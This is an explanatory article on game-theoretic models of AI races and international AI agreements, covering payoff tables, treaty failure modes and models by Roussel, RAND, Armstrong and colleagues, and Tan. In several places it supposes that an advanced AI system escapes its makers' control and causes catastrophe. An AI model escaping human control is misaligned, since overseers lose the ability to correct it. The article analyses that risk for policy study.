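# Game theory of AI agreements among many states and developers, with cheating and conflict

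## The players, their choices and the basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others decide. Economists and strategists have used it since the 1950s to analyse price wars, arms races and treaties, and more recently researchers have applied it to the development of advanced artificial intelligence. States and companies could all lose from an AI system that nobody can control, yet each may gain by building more capable systems sooner than its rivals. An AI agreement is a promise among them to restrain that development. Whether the promise lasts depends on what each party gets by keeping it, by breaking it and by never making it. Models in this field represent those three results as numbers.

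### The players and what they could agree on

A player is a state or AI developer whose choice affects the others' results. The main players are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. Some other states could not win a race alone but control something the leaders need. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Others have research talent, or cheap electricity and room for data centres. Their choices matter even to an agreement between two great powers, because a state that can't buy chips may be able to rent them abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips with measures that also covered overseas data centres renting computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,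 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Companies are players too, and their position differs from that of states in one important way: they have a government above them. A court can enforce a contract between two American developers, and a statute can bind every developer in the country. (Competition law cuts the other way, since it may forbid rivals to agree among themselves to hold back a product.)

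Treating a state as one player with one set of preferences is a simplification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks with China, spoke openly about his differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions before playing them down in November, as AsiaOne reported. Modelers who assign the United States a single number for each outcome are assuming that such disagreements have been settled.

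An agreement among these players could cap inputs, such as the number of chips a country may hold or the computing power used to train one system. It could also forbid particular capabilities, such as carrying out AI research without human supervision. A narrower agreement could ban certain uses, especially in weapons, without limiting development, or could only require each side to warn the other of accidents. In the games below, restraint means slowing or pausing capability development, alone or under an agreement. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, sacrificing some safety to do so. Two states that ban AI from firing missiles are still racing if they keep building stronger systems as fast as they can.

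No authority above states can make them keep such a promise. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such measures. An AI agreement that includes both countries therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members want to join and obey it without a higher authority to compel them.

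### One table, four outcomes

The smallest useful model has two players, State A and State B, which each choose between restraint and racing. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do. When the players play only once and neither sees the other's move before choosing, a strategy is just one of these two choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. The table below lists A's payoff before the comma and B's after it. The numbers are illustrative, and for now only their order matters, with 4 for a player's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

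| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. B has the same payoffs and so also races, which leaves each with 2 when both could have had 3 by restraining.

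An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both states show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so joint restraint is not an equilibrium. If only one state races, the other can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by racing too, so that is not an equilibrium either. If both race, a state that switches to restraint alone drops from 2 to 1, so neither switches. The joint race is therefore the only equilibrium in the table, although both states would prefer joint restraint.

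This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker added, about two suspects who each do better by confessing.

### Three orderings

The prisoner's dilemma follows from one ranking of four outcomes. A different ranking turns the same two choices into a different game. The next table lists what a player gets in each outcome under three rankings, again with illustrative numbers.

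| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trust game swaps the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state would rather share a pause than win alone, perhaps because it thinks a rushed system could escape its maker's control even if the state had no rival. Restraint is the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing, so the game has two equilibria. Joint restraint is worth 4 to each state, and a joint race is worth 2. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, though a passing hare may tempt any of them away.

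Chicken reverses the order of the two worst outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state would now rather let its rival win than have both race, just as two drivers speeding toward each other would both rather swerve than crash. The game has two equilibria, and in each, one state races and the other gives way. Each state wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to look as if it will never yield.

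Neither state can be sure what the other will do, so it helps to put in a probability. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. A's expected payoff from a choice is the average of its two possible results, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives A 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and racing gives 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of *p*.
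- In the trust game, restraint gives 1 + 3*p* and racing gives 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half.
- In chicken, restraint gives 2 + *p* and racing gives 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better when *p* is above one half.

News that B will probably hold back thus makes restraint more attractive in the trust game, makes racing more attractive in chicken, and changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Diplomats who want to know whether reassurance would help first need to know how the other government ranks the outcomes, and researchers disagree about which ranking fits Washington and Beijing.

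When a player is unsure what the other will do, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. Suppose that being the only one to restrain in the trust game is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 1. The ranking is unchanged, and joint restraint is still the best outcome for both. But restraint now gives A an expected payoff of 14*p* − 10, which exceeds the 2 + *p* from racing only when *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. Two governments that both prefer a joint pause could therefore race because each is only 90% sure that the other will pause.

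Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. With the numbers in the table, each state races half the time, so there is a one-in-four chance that both race. If a joint race were worth −20 instead of 1, each would race one time in 23, and the chance that both race would fall to 1 in 529. The worse a joint race is for the players, the less likely it becomes, but its probability never reaches zero.

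An agreement has to do something different in each game. In the trust game, it has to make each side confident enough that the other will show restraint, and inspection may do that without any threat of punishment. In chicken, it has to settle which side gives way, or set terms on which both do and hold them to those terms, because joint restraint is not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that has signed still gains 1 by racing, so a promise alone does not work and the agreement has to change the payoffs. If racing were sure to bring a penalty greater than 1, restraint would become the dominant strategy. But there is no authority above states, so the other players have to impose the penalty, and doing so may hurt them too.

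### Four ways an agreement fails

Governments have been making and breaking arms agreements for a long time, and the failures fall into four kinds that call for different remedies.

Non-participation means staying outside an agreement, which breaks no promise. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. An outsider may be a free rider, a player that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Inspections cannot solve this problem, because the outsider has not agreed to them. Members can only make joining more attractive or staying out less attractive.

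In a secret violation, a player joins an agreement and covertly develops what it forbids. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a very large covert weapons programme. The harm from a secret violation depends on the response window, the time a compliant player has to detect and answer the violation before it becomes decisive. If the violator gains a decisive lead before the others respond, the violation is a breakout, and punishment comes too late to matter.

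Most arms treaties allow open withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice; North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Unlike a secret violator, a state that withdraws warns the others, who can then resume their own programmes. Withdrawal is therefore least tempting when the others can catch up quickly.

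The last kind of failure is attack. A player that suspects a violation, or fears losing a race, may sabotage or bomb the other's facilities instead of cheating too or speeding up its own work. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel, a non-member, destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, so membership does not protect a state from an outsider who doubts that the treaty works.

A remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. Heavy penalties for violation give a cautious state a reason not to join. Strict conditions on withdrawal may push a dissatisfied member toward cheating. If members keep large data centres idle so that they can respond to a withdrawal, each also has the means for a breakout.

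### The situation in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should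 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's report of these remarks contains nothing on whether the promised session of the dialogue took place. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contained no specific new AI rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Even if both sides keep to the understanding, it restricts only one use of AI, and both remain free to race to develop the technology.

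Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. The September announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent figures in technology and politics, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has publicly supported legislation on the most advanced systems, such as transparency rules. A stricter law could require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies or let the government block risky training. Trump said in November that he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but objected to measures he thought would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear. Public support for a law does not oblige any developer to slow down. Even if Congress passed one, restraining Chinese developers would still depend on Beijing's own rules or on an agreement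 that the two governments have yet to make.

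## Which game two rival states are playing

Which game the United States and China are playing determines whether an agreement between them would mainly need penalties or inspection. Researchers have published several models of this two-state contest since the end of 2024. The papers' titles contradict one another, but their arithmetic differs much less.

### A stylised case

Suppose two equally capable states, A and B, each value winning the race at 1 and losing it at 0. If both pause, development resumes later under safe conditions and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If only one state races, it always wins the race. Whether one state races or both do, there is a 15% chance that the resulting system escapes control, a catastrophe that gives each state a payoff of −C. On this scale, C is how much worse catastrophe is than losing. The numbers are illustrative, and the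 table lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C, 0.425 − 0.15C |

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 from pausing and 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, so pausing is better when C exceeds 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33. If B races, A faces the 15% risk whatever it does, but racing too gives it an even chance of winning. Racing is then better by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe would be.

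The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma below 2.33 and a trust game above it. The game is never chicken, because a state that gives way to a rival that races doesn't escape the catastrophe.

Even past the boundary, a pause still depends on *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Pausing gives A the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 0.425/(0.15C + 0.075). This threshold is 81% at C = 3, 52% at C = 5, and 27% at C = 10.

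### Four variables and four outcomes

The 15% comes from a richer model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who ask when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work) would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely. Four variables describe the contest:

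- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. At Δ = 0 the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, has the same meaning as above and can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what building a superintelligence requires. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. When it is large, the result is closer to a coin toss.

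Each state then either pauses, which makes its system perfectly safe, or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% based on their judgement of expert surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction in those surveys are often near 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. With that value of σ, a state that races alone against an equal rival wins 82% of the time.

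That 18% changes the game. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a state that pauses against a racer cuts the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough, pausing becomes the best reply even to racing, which could never happen in the stylised case. (It also means that "pausing" here is closer to proceeding carefully, since a state that has truly stopped cannot win.)

The formulas in the paper's appendix yield four possible outcomes. The table gives the ranges of C for each outcome at W = 1 and σ = 0.1, first for equal states and then for a leader with Δ = 0.2, which would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

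| Outcome | Equal states | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive race | C below 1.59 | C below 1.35 |
| Trust game | 1.59 to 8.86 | does not arise |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | does not arise | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Mutual pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

In the pre-emptive race, each state fears its rival's victory more than it fears catastrophe. If the states are equal, this is the prisoner's dilemma. If one is moderately ahead, it can also be a race that the leader would rather avoid but joins only because the laggard will race regardless.

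In the third row, the two states have different incentives, which a symmetrical table cannot show. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader could restore its own chance to 88% by racing too, but that would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%, so it prefers to hold back in this range of C. Because the leader would pause even without a treaty, a treaty has to give the laggard a reason to pause.

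Three changes move a pair of states towards a pause:

- **A smaller prize.** With W at 0.7, equal states leave the pre-emptive race at C = 0.81 instead of 1.59, and both pause unconditionally above 5.91.
- **More uncertainty.** With σ at 0.2 the same two boundaries fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because a sprint buys less when luck decides more.
- **A wider gap.** The leader has less to gain from racing, so its own boundaries fall. The laggard's rise, and once the leader's chance of winning passes 79% the trust game disappears altogether.

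As σ approaches zero, a lone racer becomes certain to win. For equal states, the lower boundary then rises to 2.33 and the upper boundary grows without limit, which matches the stylised case.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. In it, states choose only once, know the exact size of the gap and agree on C, and the race ends with the first superintelligence. They also expect that adding players would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

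### One boundary, three scales

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation (2025), reaches a less gloomy result than its title suggests. It models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first state to build it gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If only one state accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

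Accelerating against a slow rival raises a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and it costs *c*. When the gain is larger than the cost, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is larger, they are in what RAND calls a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the trust game. Against a rival that is already accelerating, both states pay *c* anyway, so accelerating is always the best reply. (Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, but the tempting choice there is sabotage.)

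When A is 1 and both B and *x* are 0, the boundary is at *c* = 0.5. In the stylised case, a lone racer's expected cost is 0.15(1 + C), because in a catastrophe it loses its victory and suffers a further loss of C. This expected cost exceeds 0.5 when C exceeds 2.33.

A 2026 essay with the opposite title, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same conclusion. The essay assigns a value of 0 to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, W to winning and −W to losing, where W is the size of the prize. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, and D the size of the loss if that happens. A lone builder expects (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is below zero when *q* is greater than W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, a risk above 10% makes restraint the best reply to restraint.

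At a 15% risk, this formula requires catastrophe to be 5.67 times as bad as winning is good. This is the same threshold as the 2.33 in the stylised case, but the essay measures from a mutual pause, halfway between victory and defeat, instead of from defeat. If defeat is 0 and victory is 1, a catastrophe at −2.33 is 2.83 below the midpoint and victory is 0.5 above it, and 2.83 divided by 0.5 is 5.67.

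So the two papers differ on which side of the boundary real states are on, and algebra can't settle that. The essay relies partly on the views of AI company leaders. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and the author concludes that an agreement is possible given these leaders' own beliefs. This follows only if they also think catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as victory would be good. Company leaders also don't decide what governments do.

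The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that AI cannot be deterred the way nuclear weapons can. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same as firing it, and that the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, that would be true only if catastrophe were at most as bad as winning is good.

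Fear of losing cannot by itself turn the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, as the essay notes, because a state deciding whether to cheat a restrained rival isn't about to lose. But it does raise how much a state must trust its rival. With a 15% risk of a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 57% sure that its rival will show restraint. If losing is also five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 80% sure. Ash is wrong about the type of game but right that fear of a secret winner makes restraint hard to reach.

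Income earned before AGI arrives can also give states a reason to race in what would otherwise be a trust game. In a second version of the RAND model, states commit to one pace of development and collect returns each round until AGI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger exceeds the gain from racing by 0.1, so that restraint would be the best response to a restrained rival, but fast development earns 0.02 more per year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. On average, the racer collects nine years of extra income, worth 0.18. This is more than 0.1, so racing against a restrained rival is again the better choice.

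### How much trust is enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants advocates of a race their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first and understand what is at stake. It argues that even the winner would then be in terrible danger. A system that can defeat every army also threatens its maker if it escapes control. Only a very fast jump in capability would be decisive, since rivals could match gradual gains, and a fast jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Rivals who see the jump coming have a reason to attack first. And whoever controls the finished system could dominate the country that built it.

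Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Because this threshold is low, they conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

The paper's own worked example requires far greater confidence in the rival's restraint. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

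The gap between 11% and 90% comes from the payoffs. In the table, winning alone is barely better than losing, whereas in the example, defeat is as bad as extinction and a controlled victory has no drawback. A government that thinks like the second American planner needs very good inspection even though it is in a trust game. The danger of concentrated power may not restrain such a government either, since the officials who expect to control the system could count that power as a gain.

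### Would winning be decisive?

The case for racing depends on what the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI could use it to dominate the rest. They argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems without overwhelming one that is a few months behind. In their example, a leader at capability level 30 might be able to dominate a rival only if that rival were still at level 15.

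A lead of that size would be hard to keep. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five stops the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that cannot catch up might sabotage the leader instead. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build however good the designs are. Very rapid progress, with AI improving AI, could open a wide lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no state would have the advantage if that happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these arguments is conclusive.

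Neutralising a rival's nuclear weapons would be the hardest part of gaining a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

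In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, doubts that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage are not enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a joint race 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower the joint race to 1 because of its dangers, then lower racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about a decisive advantage. Racing is still the safe choice, because a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and does better by racing if its rival races. The game becomes a trust game only when they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. This change counts the benefits of a working agreement among the reasons to expect one.

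In the stylised case, a smaller prize alone can make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the loser gets 1 − W and racing carries a risk *r*. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint when C is above W/(2*r*) − 1. With *r* at 15%, halving W from 1 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 2.33 to 0.67. But if a less decisive technology is also less dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman imply, the threshold can rise instead. It reaches 4 when W is 0.5 and *r* is 5%. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore help an agreement only if the danger doesn't shrink faster than the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have grounds for thinking it wouldn't, since some of the dangers they list, such as a series of disruptions that institutions cannot absorb, don't require a decisive system.

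### The risk that governments believe in

A government acts on the risk it perceives. In the stylised case, a government that believes the risk is 5% will pause when its rival pauses only if C is above 9, and one that believes it is 1% needs C to be above 49. If both governments put C at 5 but one believes the risk is 15% and the other 5%, the first would pause if its rival did, but the second will race whatever the first does, so both race. Because one sceptical government is enough to cause a race, Abraham and colleagues make cooperation depend on both sides sharing an assessment of the danger and each knowing that the other holds it.

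Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the month before. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues find little concern in the current administration about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. C is also a ratio, so it may not have changed if leaders have come both to fear AI more and to value victory more.

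Beliefs about the rival matter as well. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is an odd way to run a race. They warn that talk of a race could start one. Their critics can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plan is not a state's. (Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the four-variable model, so their agreement is not three independent findings.)

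The warning matters only in a trust game, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever it believes about its rival. Grace (2026) observes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies visibly going fast may not be serving their own interests by doing so, and the same is true of states. A joint race is an equilibrium in both games, so watching two governments race does not reveal whether reassurance could stop them. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side credibly promise to hold back if the other does. A rival would keep that bargain in a trust game but would accept it and cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

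## Why developers race toward a system they expect to do harm

Developers can choose levels of caution between racing and pausing. Even a developer that never considers a pause must decide how long to test its system, and a rival may finish first while it tests. If the winner's system then escapes control, the damage also reaches the more careful developers. These two risks can lead a developer to build a system even when it expects a loss from it.

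### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to its builder and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

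Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the system works with probability *s* whoever builds it. But the team also adds a failure risk of ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), which is the equilibrium safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, every team is completely safe. Safety therefore falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*). It rises with µ, because lowering safety adds little to a team's chance of winning when differences in capability are large.

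Fear of disaster still makes teams more careful in this model, because each team takes into account that cutting corners makes disaster more likely if it wins. If C is again the harm from a catastrophe, enmity is 1/(1 + C), so a worse catastrophe means less enmity and more care. With two teams and µ at 0.5, the safety level is 0.25 when C is 0 and reaches 1 when C is 3.

### What rivals know about each other

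Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for some illustrative values.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Spread µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
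| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so disaster happens only if a weak team wins. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that a weak team wins falls much faster than the chance of a close finish, so private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge. At low enmity and low µ, public knowledge is safer, as in the third row. A leader needs a lead of only *e* to be completely safe, and once everyone can see that lead, the runner-up has no reason to contest it.

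Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when each team knows only its own capability and µ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team can win only if all five are weak. Splitting up developers on this basis would be unwise, because if they learn one another's capabilities, the benefit disappears and the risk is 22%.

In the models so far, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version. Its key variable is decisiveness, *m*, which measures how reliably a lead in performance results in victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because sacrificing safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

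Luck also affects whether openness makes a race more dangerous. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a state that is level with its rival gains little by cutting back on safety, and a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. So the warning about openness applies to close contests between bitter rivals near the finish, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

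Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had only four. They suggest that honest disclosure by the Soviets might have prevented the rush. But by their own account the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The atomic bomb is a better example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing their results. Once it became clear how to build a bomb, the United States concealed its work and spent heavily to finish quickly.

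### The damage that cancels out

In these models, each player controls how dangerous its own system is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers a later stage, when the system is ready and all that remains undecided is who deploys it first. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that the system is safe, S the follower's share of the value, I the leader's investment, and D the damage that a catastrophe does to each player.

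- The leader's payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower's payoff is SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, because a follower suffers the same catastrophe as a leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I, which does not contain D. Going first is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however great the damage would be. In the stylised contest between two states, the damage also had no effect on the choice once the rival was racing.

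If the follower's share S is 0.2, the probability of safety π is 0.8, the investment I is 1 and the damage D is 10, going first is better than following when the value V is above about 2.08. The leader expects a gain only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or about 4.69. Between these two values, a player deploys even though it expects a loss. At V = 3, for example, the leader expects −1.08 and the follower −1.52.

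Tan calls this interval the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens it. The next table shows this effect, keeping the other numbers unchanged. The last column gives the value above which the two players together would gain, counting the damage to both.

| Damage D | Going first beats following | Leader expects a gain | Both together gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 2.08 | above 2.19 | above 2.25 |
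| 10 | above 2.08 | above 4.69 | above 6.25 |
| 100 | above 2.08 | above 32.8 | above 51.3 |

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that D must exceed IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is 1.67 here, for the interval to exist. If the follower gets nothing, any expected damage is enough.

In Tan's comparison, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike is safe if its rival refrains too. Waiting is worth about 0, so the possible damage counts only against attacking. With the same investment and a 0.8 chance that the strike succeeds, attacking is worthwhile if the value of winning exceeds 3.75 when the damage is 10, or 26.25 when it is 100. Greater potential damage therefore deters a nuclear attacker but doesn't change an AI developer's choice.

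Tan also expects limited disasters, or "warning shots", to fail as a deterrent, because they don't reduce the prize for winning. That holds if players learn from the disaster only that D is large. If they also halve their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, going first is worthwhile only when the prize value is above 4.17, because a system that will probably fail is less attractive. The suicide region still widens, because the value needed for an expected gain rises to about 21.9.

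As evidence, Tan points out that China and the United States sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Governments that thought the danger was small would have done the same, so the acceleration cannot show that they expected a loss.

### Where shared damage still deters

The damage cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy, because only then is a player that waits sure to get the follower's payoff. Suppose instead that a player which holds back has a chance *q* that its rival will hold back too, so that nobody deploys and both get 0. The size of the damage then affects the decision, even if *q* is small. At V = 3 and D = 10, waiting is worth −1.52(1 − *q*), which beats the −1.08 from deploying once *q* is above 29%. If the damage is 100, a chance of about 2% is enough.

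This also explains how Tan's result can be consistent with that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough danger makes joint restraint an equilibrium. Tan replies that their finding describes the time before a race, while the cancellation applies once a rival's acceleration is the default. They then disagree about whether rivals who are already racing can still expect each other to stop.

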